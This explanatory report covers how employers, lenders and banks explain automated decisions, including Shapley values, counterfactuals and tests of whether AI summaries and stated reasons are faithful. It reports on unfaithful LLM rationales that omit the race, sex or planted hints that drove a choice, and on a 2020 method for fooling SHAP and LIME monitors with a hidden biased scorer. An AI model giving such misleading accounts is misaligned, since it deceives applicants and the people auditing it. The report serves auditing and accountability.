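> Dear Ms Santos, you asked why we rejected your application. Software compared your CV with the job description and with the records of people we have hired, and ranked it 4,012th out of 10,000. Our recruiters read only the 1,000 highest-ranked applications, so nobody had read yours when we rejected it. The software gave most weight to nursing qualifications and ward experience. It recorded your four years on a surgical ward correctly, but it did not recognise your nursing degree from Manila and treated you as unqualified. That was our mistake. With the degree, you would have ranked about 700th,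 and a recruiter would have read your application. Ms Brandt, who took no part in the first selection, will now read it and decide by 30 May. She can invite you to interview whatever your rank, and we are keeping a place free until then. You may send her anything you would like her to consider. We are also checking the other applications with foreign nursing degrees.

The reply gives Ms Santos her own data and the principles of the ranking without revealing anything about other applicants. The unfilled interview place matters because a reassessment is of little use once the employer has filled the job. The work of writing such replies is manageable if few people ask. If 3% of the 9,500 rejected applicants did so and each answer took 15 minutes, the employer would need about 71 hours.

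EU law does not generally entitle a rejected applicant to know whom the employer hired instead. But in *Meister*, a 2012 case about a software job, the CJEU held that an employer's refusal to give any information may count among the facts that suggest discrimination. An employer that ignores a letter like Ms Santos's therefore takes a legal risk even where the GDPR does not require an explanation.

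### Which rights cover the four systems

The AI Act rights in the table start on 2 December 2027 and don't cover systems that are exempt because of their age.

| System | Notice | Reasons | Way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ranking | GDPR, if nobody opens the file; Article 26(11) AI Act for all applicants | GDPR, if nobody opens the file; Article 86 AI Act if a recruiter decides on the basis of the ranking | Human intervention under the GDPR, if nobody opens the file; otherwise a complaint or a discrimination claim |
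| Credit score | Consumer Credit Directive, as applied by national law; GDPR for automated refusals; Article 26(11) AI Act | Consumer Credit Directive, on request; GDPR for automated refusals; Article 86 AI Act where neither provides an explanation, for example for some mortgages | Human review under the Consumer Credit Directive; human intervention under the GDPR for automated refusals |
| Claims triage | GDPR, if the label in effect decides the claim | GDPR, if the label in effect decides the claim; otherwise insurance law | Human intervention under the GDPR, if the label in effect decides the claim; otherwise the insurer's appeal process or a court |
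| Complaint summary | No specific notice in ordinary use | No explanation of the summary, but a copy of it under the GDPR's right of access | Correction of inaccurate personal data; a complaint about the bank's reply |

If the Commission's exclusion for claims management doesn't cover the insurer's tool, patients are also entitled to the notice in Article 26(11) and the explanation in Article 86.

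The bank's customer has the fewest rights, but a copy of the summary may be all she needs. If she wrote that somebody else made the payment and the summary describes a dispute about fees, she can see the error by comparing the two. Few customers will think to ask for it, since the bank doesn't have to tell them that a summary exists unless they request their data.

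## Working out the reasons for a score

The lender's letter to Ms Novak named an unpaid phone debt as the factor that lowered her score most. If a lender uses a simple formula, an officer can read the reasons off a sheet of paper. If it uses a complex model, it needs a second calculation to estimate them, and the result depends on choices the lender makes.

### Reasons read off a scorecard

A scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds up the points. Statisticians have worked on scoring consumer credit since 1941, and lenders had settled on logistic regression by the 1990s, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Logistic regression estimates the odds of repayment, meaning the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults.

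Suppose that 20% of past borrowers who repaid had missed a payment in the year before they applied, compared with 50% of those who defaulted. The "weight of evidence" of a missed payment is the logarithm of the first share divided by the second, ln(0.20/0.50) = −0.92. For borrowers with no missed payment, it is ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47. The gap of 1.39 is the logarithm of 4, so the odds of repayment for borrowers who missed a payment are a quarter of those for borrowers who didn't. On a common scale, every 20 points doubles the odds, so a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points. If two characteristics overlap, the regression adjusts their weights so that the score doesn't count the same weakness twice.

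One applicant's scorecard might look like this.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in the past year | One missed | 90 | 130 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | Under two years | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Loan repayments as a share of income | Under 20% | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Time in current job | Over three years | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Total | | 540 | 600 | 60 |

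The applicant is 30 points short of the cut-off of 570, and the last column shows why. The lender can turn these reasons into reason codes, which are short statements of the factors that lowered a score. In the United States, the official commentary in CFPB's *Interp 9* requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, but it lets a notice say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The lender should still explain how each factor counted against the applicant, because an applicant who has to guess can do little with the reason.

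### How Shapley values divide the lost points

The lender now replaces the scorecard with a gradient-boosted model, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. A tree can check for a missed payment and then for a short history, so the model can learn that the combination is worse than the sum of the two factors. Suppose it gives 600 points to an applicant with no adverse factor, takes off 40 for a missed payment and 20 for a short history, and takes off a further 30 if both are present. The same applicant now scores 510.

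The missed payment accounts for 40 of the 90 lost points and the short history for 20. The remaining 30 belong to neither factor alone. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among several players. Software that explains models applies the rule to factors and points:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is factor i's share, and n is the number of factors. The sum covers every set S of factors that doesn't contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The value v(S) is the score of an applicant who has the real applicant's values for the factors in S and a reference applicant's values for the others. The second bracket is the change in the score when factor i switches from the reference value to the real one. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which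 exactly the factors in S switch before i.

With two factors there are two orders, and each counts for half.

| Order of switching | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 600 to 560: −40 | 560 to 510: −50 |
| Short history first | 580 to 510: −70 | 600 to 580: −20 |
| Average, the Shapley value | −55 | −35 |

The shares add up to the 90 lost points, and the rule splits the extra 30 evenly. A lender with 40 factors would have to consider more than a trillion sets, so software uses shortcuts. The best-known family of methods is SHAP. Its TreeSHAP version uses the structure of decision trees, and KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. Another method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of the application and has the model score them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, and the weights in that formula serve as the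 reasons.

### What would have changed the decision

To find a counterfactual, the lender alters the application and runs the model again.

| Application | Score | Result at a cut-off of 570 |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 510 | Refused |
| Without the missed payment | 580 | Accepted |
| Without the short history | 560 | Refused |
| Without either | 600 | Accepted |

Shapley values divide the score gap between this applicant and a reference applicant among the factors, so they suit a list of the main reasons. They don't predict what happens if one factor changes. If an officer told the applicant that the missed payment lowered her score by 55 points, she would expect 565 without it, which is still a refusal. Removing it actually adds 70 points and gets her the loan. If the payment was on time, she needs the counterfactual, because only it shows that correcting the entry would reverse the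 decision.

Counterfactuals can also be incomplete. At a cut-off of 555, removing either factor would be enough to change the decision, so the lender could mention only one. At 590, both would have to be removed, so an accurate statement has to name both. The lender should decide beforehand how many counterfactuals to report and in what order. Some changes are also beyond the applicant's control, since she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting and can't undo a payment she really missed. Telling her the result without the missed payment helps her check the file, but suggesting that she miss no payments for the next 12 months would be advice, which the lender should give only after running the model on that case.

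### How the reference applicant changes the reasons

The shares of −55 and −35 come from comparing the applicant with someone who has no adverse factors. Other comparisons give different reasons for the same score of 510.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse factor | 600 | −55 | −35 |
| Accepted despite a short history | 580 | −70 | 0 |
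| Average of the two above | 590 | −62.5 | −17.5 |
| Refused, with a missed payment and a long history | 560 | 0 | −50 |

The short history isn't a reason at all in the second row and is the only reason in the last, yet every row is arithmetically correct. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that shares that add up exactly only account for the comparison the lender chose and don't show that it was the right one. The official US commentary accepts a comparison with applicants at or just above the pass mark, as well as one with all applicants. A refused borrower wants to know why others got a loan and she didn't, so accepted applicants just above the pass mark are the better choice for the letter. The lender should write down which comparison it will use before it scores anyone, since otherwise staff could pick whichever one gives the least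 embarrassing reason.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) works through a credit-card model that declines anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%. One declined applicant had a risk of 29.4%. The age of her credit explained 59.5% of the difference in risk between her and an approved applicant, and recent credit inquiries explained about 31%. Her average balance was also very different from the approved applicant's, but it contributed little because the model gave it little weight. The number of accounts past due contributed nothing because it was the same for both applicants.

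Grouping factors raises a similar problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large share for the group doesn't show whether the applicant used too much of her limit, owed too much or had too low a limit, and she would respond differently to each. The lender also generally can't add up the shares of the individual factors to get the group's share, so it has to calculate the group as a unit.

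### How far the methods disagree

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and explained its scores with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but agreed much less on their order. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and could be due to chance. A letter that lists only two or three reasons could therefore give different ones depending on the method.

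Results on the German Credit data, a standard research dataset, are similar. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME showed coherent patterns for the length and amount of the loan and the state of the applicant's current account. In general, however, the three methods don't always agree on the size or even the direction of a factor's effect. The paper treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement isn't proof, because all three methods may share a flaw.

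LIME can also produce different weights when run twice on the same application, because its altered copies are random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which LIME's results varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Replacing exact ages with age bands changed LIME's order of factors less than running it again did. A lender could fix the random numbers so that every run gives the same answer, but this would only hide the instability.

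Even a perfect explanation method would explain only the model in use. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that made the same predictions. It found that tree-based and linear models still relied on systematically different factors. Two lenders could therefore give the same borrower different reasons for refusing her. Both could be right about their own models, but neither would necessarily have identified why she might default.

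Some critics object to the theory behind SHAP. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models for which even exact SHAP scores mislead about which factors matter, so approximation isn't the cause. These constructed cases don't show how often this happens in lending, but they are a good reason for the lender to check each main reason by removing the factor and scoring the application again. If the score hardly changes, either the factor doesn't belong in the letter or it matters only in combination with another factor, which the letter should also name.

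### Hiding a biased model, and what officers gain from explanations

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a company can deceive both SHAP and LIME. The two methods feed the model artificial applicants, many of whom could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. A dishonest company can add a program that detects these applicants and scores them with a harmless formula, while scoring real applicants with a discriminatory one. The explanation then describes the harmless formula. An authority can avoid this deception by submitting realistic pairs of applications that differ only in, say, sex, since the program can't distinguish them from real ones. A company can also mislead without such a program, by choosing a convenient reference applicant or reporting only one of several counterfactuals.

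Even honest explanations may not improve an officer's decisions, as the results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who saw a simple model and its weights were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing its workings also made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Estimating apartment prices differs from deciding on loans, but a loan officer with ten minutes per case and a chart of 40 factors is in a similar position. One or two checkable reasons are probably more useful than the full chart.

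Some lenders may want a language model to turn the numbers into prose. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model, giving it only the top factors and whether each one raised or lowered the risk. In one case they audited, the text said that three of the four factors raised the risk when the figures showed that they lowered it. They had already restricted the instructions and the input, so they concluded that the text has to be checked after the model writes it. A short program can do this by comparing each factor in the letter, and its direction, with the calculation. One failure in a small model doesn't show how often larger models make this mistake, but a refused borrower has no way to spot it.

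### Whether the lender needs a complex model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and instead use interpretable ones, such as scorecards, whose workings people can follow directly. Her main argument was that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the assumption that a model must be opaque to be accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful columns such as income and debts.

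The main reply is that using a less accurate model wrongs people too. Researchers compare credit models by their AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and one AUC point is 0.01. A 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on several credit datasets, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports that combined models consistently gained three to five AUC points. With that gain, a model would score the borrower who repays higher in three to five more of every 100 such pairs.

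Newer interpretable models have narrowed the gap, at least outside credit. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits a separate curve for each factor, adds a few terms for pairs of factors and sums the results. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9188 for the EBM and 0.9174 for LightGBM, an opaque model, on 40 general datasets. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was ahead by about a tenth of an AUC point. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model in a 2018 credit competition organised by the scoring company FICO and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

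A gain in AUC may also have little effect on decisions. Pratama and Tseng's combined model beat the best single model by 1.4 AUC points. At the threshold they chose, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a random forest, another opaque method, and cut the cost of errors by less than 2%.

The lender can settle the question for its own applicants by building both kinds of model and comparing how many people each wrongly refuses. Suppose the opaque model wrongly refuses 80 applicants in every 1,000, the interpretable model wrongly refuses 90, and both let through the same number of defaults. With 28,000 applications a month, the opaque model would approve 280 more people who would repay, and it would be hard to justify refusing them to keep a simpler model. If the difference is two or three people in 1,000, the interpretable model is the better choice, because refused borrowers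 can then find errors that an estimated explanation might hide.

Hybrid models keep the scorecard and add a few combinations of factors found with a tree-based model. In the example, the lender would list 40 points for the missed payment, 20 for the short history and another 30 for having both, so it wouldn't need Shapley values to divide the extra 30. The applicant would see exactly how the formula calculated her score, although the lender would still have to choose whom to compare her with.

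### Reasons written by a language model

Hiring tools often start from free text, for which no scorecard exists. In the typical process Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts facts from the CV and the job description and converts both into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores each applicant by how similar the vectors are, or gets a score directly from a language model, and ranks the applicants. Individual numbers in a vector don't stand for a qualification or a year of experience, so the score can't be broken down into points for each.

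A language model can write its reasons next to the score, and they usually sound sensible, for example "strong ward experience, but no evidence of leading a team". However, the model produces these reasons as it does any other text, by generating likely words, so they aren't guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that they describe what determined the score. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't.

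In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and chose the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the sexes and left everything else unchanged, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never sex.

More capable models' explanations also omitted factors that had influenced their decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told several models to screen CVs without discriminating. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. Neither keyword searches nor a second model found any mention of race or sex in the stated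 reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Luo and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, the explanation mentioned the hint in only 22.5% of cases for one model and 12% for another, after a correction for chance. Both were fairly small open models, and a planted hint is cruder than anything in a normal CV.

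Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on descriptions of patients, employees and others. A second model predicted how the first would answer a similar case, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in the predictions' accuracy, and helped more than explanations written by other, stronger models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five models used as predictors got the similar case wrong.

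Both sets of results can be true, because an explanation that names the main factors improves predictions even if it leaves out one that shouldn't have counted. For a rejected applicant, the omitted factor may be the one that matters. Mayne and colleagues also found that when models predicted people's income, misleading explanations most often involved changes in education and occupation, while changes in protected characteristics such as sex, race and age made little difference. Some models may simply be bad at describing how they use ordinary qualifications.

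Asking for reasons doesn't make the ranking fairer either. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 CVs with the same qualifications but different languages, hobbies and volunteer work, chosen to suggest a particular ethnicity and sex. They had 18 models assess the CVs with and without a request for a short rationale. When models compared two CVs, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly with the rationale, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models improved and others got worse, so this is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

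### Testing a stated reason by changing one detail

The employer can't look inside a third party's model, but it can change a CV and score it again. The following procedure tests for both kinds of failure.

1. Score the original CV about 20 times. Answers and reasons can vary between identical runs, so a single run proves little, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues.
2. Change the detail that the model gave as its reason. If the score doesn't move, the reason is unsound.
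3. Restore the CV, then change a detail that the model didn't mention, such as the name, a hobby or the country of a degree. If the score moves, the explanation is incomplete.
4. Add an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place, to find out how much any edit changes the score.
5. Repeat the test on many CVs, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

Each edit should change one thing and whatever necessarily follows from it. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for testing explanations, includes instructions like this for CV statements. If the tester adds two years of experience, the job dates must change too, but the degree and writing style must stay the same. Wording needs special care because *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that rewriting a CV without changing the applicant's competence reversed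 a large share of decisions, even in the models that were best at recognising stronger candidates.

Suppose the tool gives a nurse's CV 62 out of 100, and the model writes that she lacks experience leading a team. The employer runs each version 20 times.

| Change to the CV | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Led a team of six nurses for two years | 71 |
| Irrelevant sentence of the same length | 63 |
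| Nursing degree from Madrid instead of Manila | 74 |
| Different name | 62 |

If the scores of identical runs typically differ from their average by two points, a gap of one point between two versions may be chance, but a gap of nine or twelve points is very unlikely to be. Team experience therefore does affect the score, as the model's explanation stated, but the origin of the degree affects it more and was left out. That effect may be legitimate, since nurses who trained in another EU country usually have their qualifications recognised automatically. If so, the employer should say this in its reply. If the employer doesn't care where a nurse trained, it has found a fault in the tool.

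Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on short encyclopedia profiles instead of CVs. Open models chose one profile and named a fact that a rejected one lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence with that fact to the rejected profile. In one of three set-ups, this changed the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, and in the other two it made no reliable difference. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the rejected profile the model had mentioned than in one it hadn't, so the control in step 4 is necessary.

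The format of the tool's question can also distort the test. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs. When a model had to choose between two CVs, their order significantly affected its choice. They found little or no bias linked to names, but the models' decisions often didn't match their stated reasons. *Beyond the Name* (2026) also warns that the effects of forced choices and CV order can look like discrimination. In its own tests, scores for minority and majority applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. An employer should therefore test its tool in the form it uses, and run any comparison in both orders.

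The direction of a bias may change too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs of CVs identical except for the name, in which a racial bias reversed between generations of models. A tool that passed last year's test may fail after an update, with a bias in either direction.

The employer should not rely on asking the model what would have changed its decision. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models asked for such counterfactuals tend to propose either changes too large to be informative or small ones that don't change the answer.

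Luo and colleagues propose a remedy for incomplete reasons. A second model lists the details in the input and removes those the explanation didn't credit, and the first model answers again without them. In the test with planted hints, this raised the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation mentioned from about 0.3 to about 0.9. For the nurse, this would mean scoring her CV again without her name, her hobbies and the place of her degree, if the rationale mentioned none of them. The method works only if the second model identifies the details correctly. It could also remove a qualification that the first model left out of its explanation, so the employer would have to keep everything in the CV that relates to a stated job requirement.

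A recruiter can still use an untested rationale as a list of claims to check. In Rastogi's experiments, about 32% of the specific complaints concerned a fact that was actually in the profile. If the model writes that a nurse has no degree, the recruiter can check the education section of her CV within a minute.

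## Checking AI summaries of complaints

A complaints officer who reads only an AI summary has a harder task than a recruiter who can check a model's stated reason against the CV, because nothing in the summary prompts the officer to look for the facts it leaves out. The summary determines which problem the officer tries to solve, even though it doesn't recommend an outcome.

### One letter, two summaries

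Suppose that a customer, Mrs Weber, writes to the bank. The sentences are numbered for reference.

> (1) On 3 May somebody took €1,840 out of my account through a shop I have never heard of. (2) I was in hospital until 9 May and my phone was at home. (3) When I rang you on 10 May, your colleague told me that I must have approved it, because somebody had entered my code, and that I should ask the shop for a refund. (4) Then my rent didn't go through and you charged me €35. (5) My husband did our banking, and since he died in March I can't keep on top of it. (6) I have been skipping my heart tablets so that I can pay the landlord. (7) I want my money back, and I want a copy of everything you have about me.

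A bad summary could read like this:

> Customer contacted us about a €35 fee for a failed rent payment, following a purchase from an online shop. She approved the purchase with her code and knows that she should contact the shop. She finds it difficult to manage her banking and requests a refund.

An officer who reads this will probably waive the €35 and close the case.

| Fault | What Mrs Weber wrote | What the officer reads | Likely result |
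|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Somebody else made the payment while she was in hospital | "A purchase" | Nobody investigates fraud |
| Wrong attribution | An employee claimed that she had approved it | "She approved the purchase" | The officer takes the point as admitted |
| Lost date and amount | €1,840 on 3 May | Only the €35 fee | The refund is far too small |
| Softened tone, missed vulnerability | She is recently widowed and skipping heart tablets | "Finds it difficult" | The case waits in the normal queue |
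| Missed legal claims | She wants the payment refunded and a copy of her data | "Requests a refund" | The bank misses two deadlines |

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after the customer reports it. A record that somebody used the customer's code doesn't necessarily prove that the customer approved the payment. Under the GDPR, the bank has one month to answer a request for personal data.

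A good summary keeps these facts and shows where each one came from:

> The customer says that somebody else took €1,840 from her account on 3 May through a shop she does not know (1), while she was in hospital without her phone (2). On 10 May our employee told her that the use of her code meant she had approved the payment, and referred her to the shop (3). Her rent payment then failed and we charged her €35 (4). She was widowed in March and is struggling with her banking (5). She is skipping heart medication to pay rent (6). She wants the money back and a copy of her data (7). She does not say how somebody obtained her code.

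This version is about three-quarters as long as the letter, so the officer might as well read the letter. Summaries are worth the risk only for long files, which may be getting more common because complainants use AI too. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) describes submissions of more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Harris is chief operating officer of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

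### How often summaries go wrong

AI summaries did poorly in an early trial. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama2-70B for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial services regulator. The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five ASIC employees, who didn't know that a model had written some of the summaries, gave the human ones 61 of 75 points and the model's 35, as Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports. They also thought the model could create extra work because staff would have to check its facts. The testers spent only a week adjusting one model, so the trial is evidence only about early 2024 systems.

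Newer models write fluently, but human summaries are still more informative. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank summaries by humans, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models without knowing who had written which. The raters placed the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4's and Claude's were more coherent. The texts included news, science and EU law but no complaints, and a busy officer's own notes may be worse than the human summaries in the study.

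Medicine has more detailed error counts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), which ran three commercial note-writing products on the same 142 medical consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

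In another study, *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries, and 24 of the summaries had at least one that both considered clinically meaningful. But both confirmed only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them had confirmed. The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, so the bank has to decide what counts and measure its own summariser.

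A second model could check the first one's summaries, but Fox and colleagues found that such judges are much better at noticing added or altered facts than missing ones. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error. Judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

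Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Fox works at Composo, an AI evaluation company that would benefit commercially if ordinary checks were weak.

One customer support result seems to contradict this. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge matched an expert auditor's verdicts on 522 cases better than human annotators did on almost every measure. But the judge answered three fixed questions: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, captured what the agent had promised and was true to the conversation. Like a list of facts, these questions give a model specific things to check.

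### When the same facts produce different summaries

Omissions can also affect one group more than another. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to create a version of each record with the person's sex swapped, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

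Google's Gemma used 15,065 physical-health terms in the summaries about men and 14,391 in those about women. For mental health, the figures were 3,623 and 3,351, and for the word "unable", 373 and 276. In one pair of summaries, the man's mentioned "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in all the summaries, so the differences came mainly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions, not inventing men's. Llama 3 showed no significant differences.

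The average gap for physical health was under 5%, and Rickman tested small models from 2024 and counted words rather than measuring decisions about care. But if a summary leaves out one illness, an officer may not treat the complaint as urgent. Llama 3's result suggests that a bank can reduce the problem by testing models before it chooses one. A good result in one setting isn't enough, though. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content.

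### What organisations report about their own tools

Banks use these tools partly to save time. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* reports that AI call summaries and simplified complaint responses have saved its retail bank more than 70,000 hours. Barclays' US consumer bank summarises calls under headings such as the reason for the call, the actions taken and the next steps, according to Financial IT's *Barclays Harnesses GenAI to Deliver World-Class Customer Service* (2026). A detail like Mrs Weber's heart tablets wouldn't fit easily under any of these headings.

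When the insurer Hollard tested AI summaries of claims files, it reported no invented content, but the system didn't pick up sentiment and so missed possible vulnerabilities in some cases (Insurance Business, *Hollard tests AI to streamline consultants' claims file reviews*). Harris also warns that firms' automated triage may miss signs of vulnerability.

Some public complaints bodies limit what staff may do with a summary. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement* allows staff to use summaries to assign complaints to teams and find urgent ones, but never to decide what action to take. A summary that left out the tablets would still put Mrs Weber in the wrong queue.

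In the UK, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) requires trained staff to validate every AI output before they use it in formal casework. If staff rely on an unchecked, inaccurate summary in a way that would affect a complainant, they must report this as an incident. The policy's promise of a human decision applies only to complaints that have passed triage.

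The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures on AI summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. (In the EU, Annex III lists helping authorities to examine asylum applications as a high-risk use.) In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Summaries cut the time decision-makers took to review a transcript by 23 minutes (32%), but this apparently doesn't count the specialists' time. In a survey, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered, so that is probably six people.

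Interviewees said that the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because participants in the American hiring experiment followed recommendations they considered poor. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test for differences between all groups. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign group's critique, raises the question of how the 9% was distributed by nationality and language.

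### Duties that apply to any summariser

The GDPR covers the bank's summariser even though the tool normally falls outside Annex III. It requires personal data to be accurate and processing to be fair, and the bank must be able to show both. "She approved the purchase" is an inaccurate record about Mrs Weber, and keeping her accurate letter on file doesn't help if officers act on the summary. She can have the record corrected and missing information added. The fairness requirement is a good reason to test whether the model treats groups of customers differently.

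In their 2014 guidelines, the European banking and securities authorities expect financial firms to gather and investigate all relevant evidence about a complaint, answer in plain language and thoroughly explain any decision that doesn't fully satisfy the customer. For complaints about payments, the Payment Services Directive normally gives the bank 15 business days to reply.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to investigate complaints "competently, diligently and impartially". Firms must send a final response within eight weeks for most complaints and within 15 business days for most payment complaints. The regulator's Consumer Duty also expects firms to resolve problems fairly and promptly without leaving them to the Ombudsman (Insurance Business, *Financial services complaints drop to two-year low*).

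These rules don't forbid summaries or require an officer to read every page of a file. But an officer who reads only the bad summary hasn't investigated the €1,840 payment, and an ombudsman who later reads the letter will see that from its first sentence.

### A checking procedure

Every statement in a summary should link to the passage it came from, and the software should reject any statement without a link. An officer who follows the link from "She approved the purchase" reaches sentence 3 and sees that an employee claimed this. Links also save time. Some Home Office staff said they gained little because the pilot's summaries had no references, which the designers had left out to keep the tool simple. Links also partly answer a legal objection to that tool. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, the tool creates new text for the decision-maker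 instead of organising the existing source.

Links don't reveal omissions, so the bank also needs a list of facts that must appear. For each item, the model should give a linked fact or write "not stated":

- who made any disputed payment, according to the customer;
- every amount and date;
- what the bank's employees said or promised;
- everything the customer asks for, including copies of data and compensation;
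- any mention of fraud, discrimination, a lawyer or an ombudsman;
- illness, bereavement, money problems or difficulty using the bank's services.

The model can wrongly write "not stated", so a word search should check the original for terms such as "hospital", "died" and "tablets". Transcripts of calls also need checking, because their errors carry over into the summaries. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles financial disputes, is piloting call transcription and intends to review the transcripts, according to *AFCA in no rush on AI tools*.

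Officers should read the original whenever:

1. it is no longer than a page or two;
2. the customer denies making a payment, or alleges fraud or discrimination;
3. the summary or the word search shows a sign of vulnerability;
4. the officer intends to reject any part of the complaint;
5. the customer has complained about the same matter before;
6. the letter is in a language, or the call has a sound quality, for which nobody has tested the tool.

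The fourth rule would not have protected Mrs Weber, because an officer who waived the €35 would think the bank had accepted her complaint in full. In its reply, the bank should therefore list the issues it has dealt with and ask the customer whether it has missed any.

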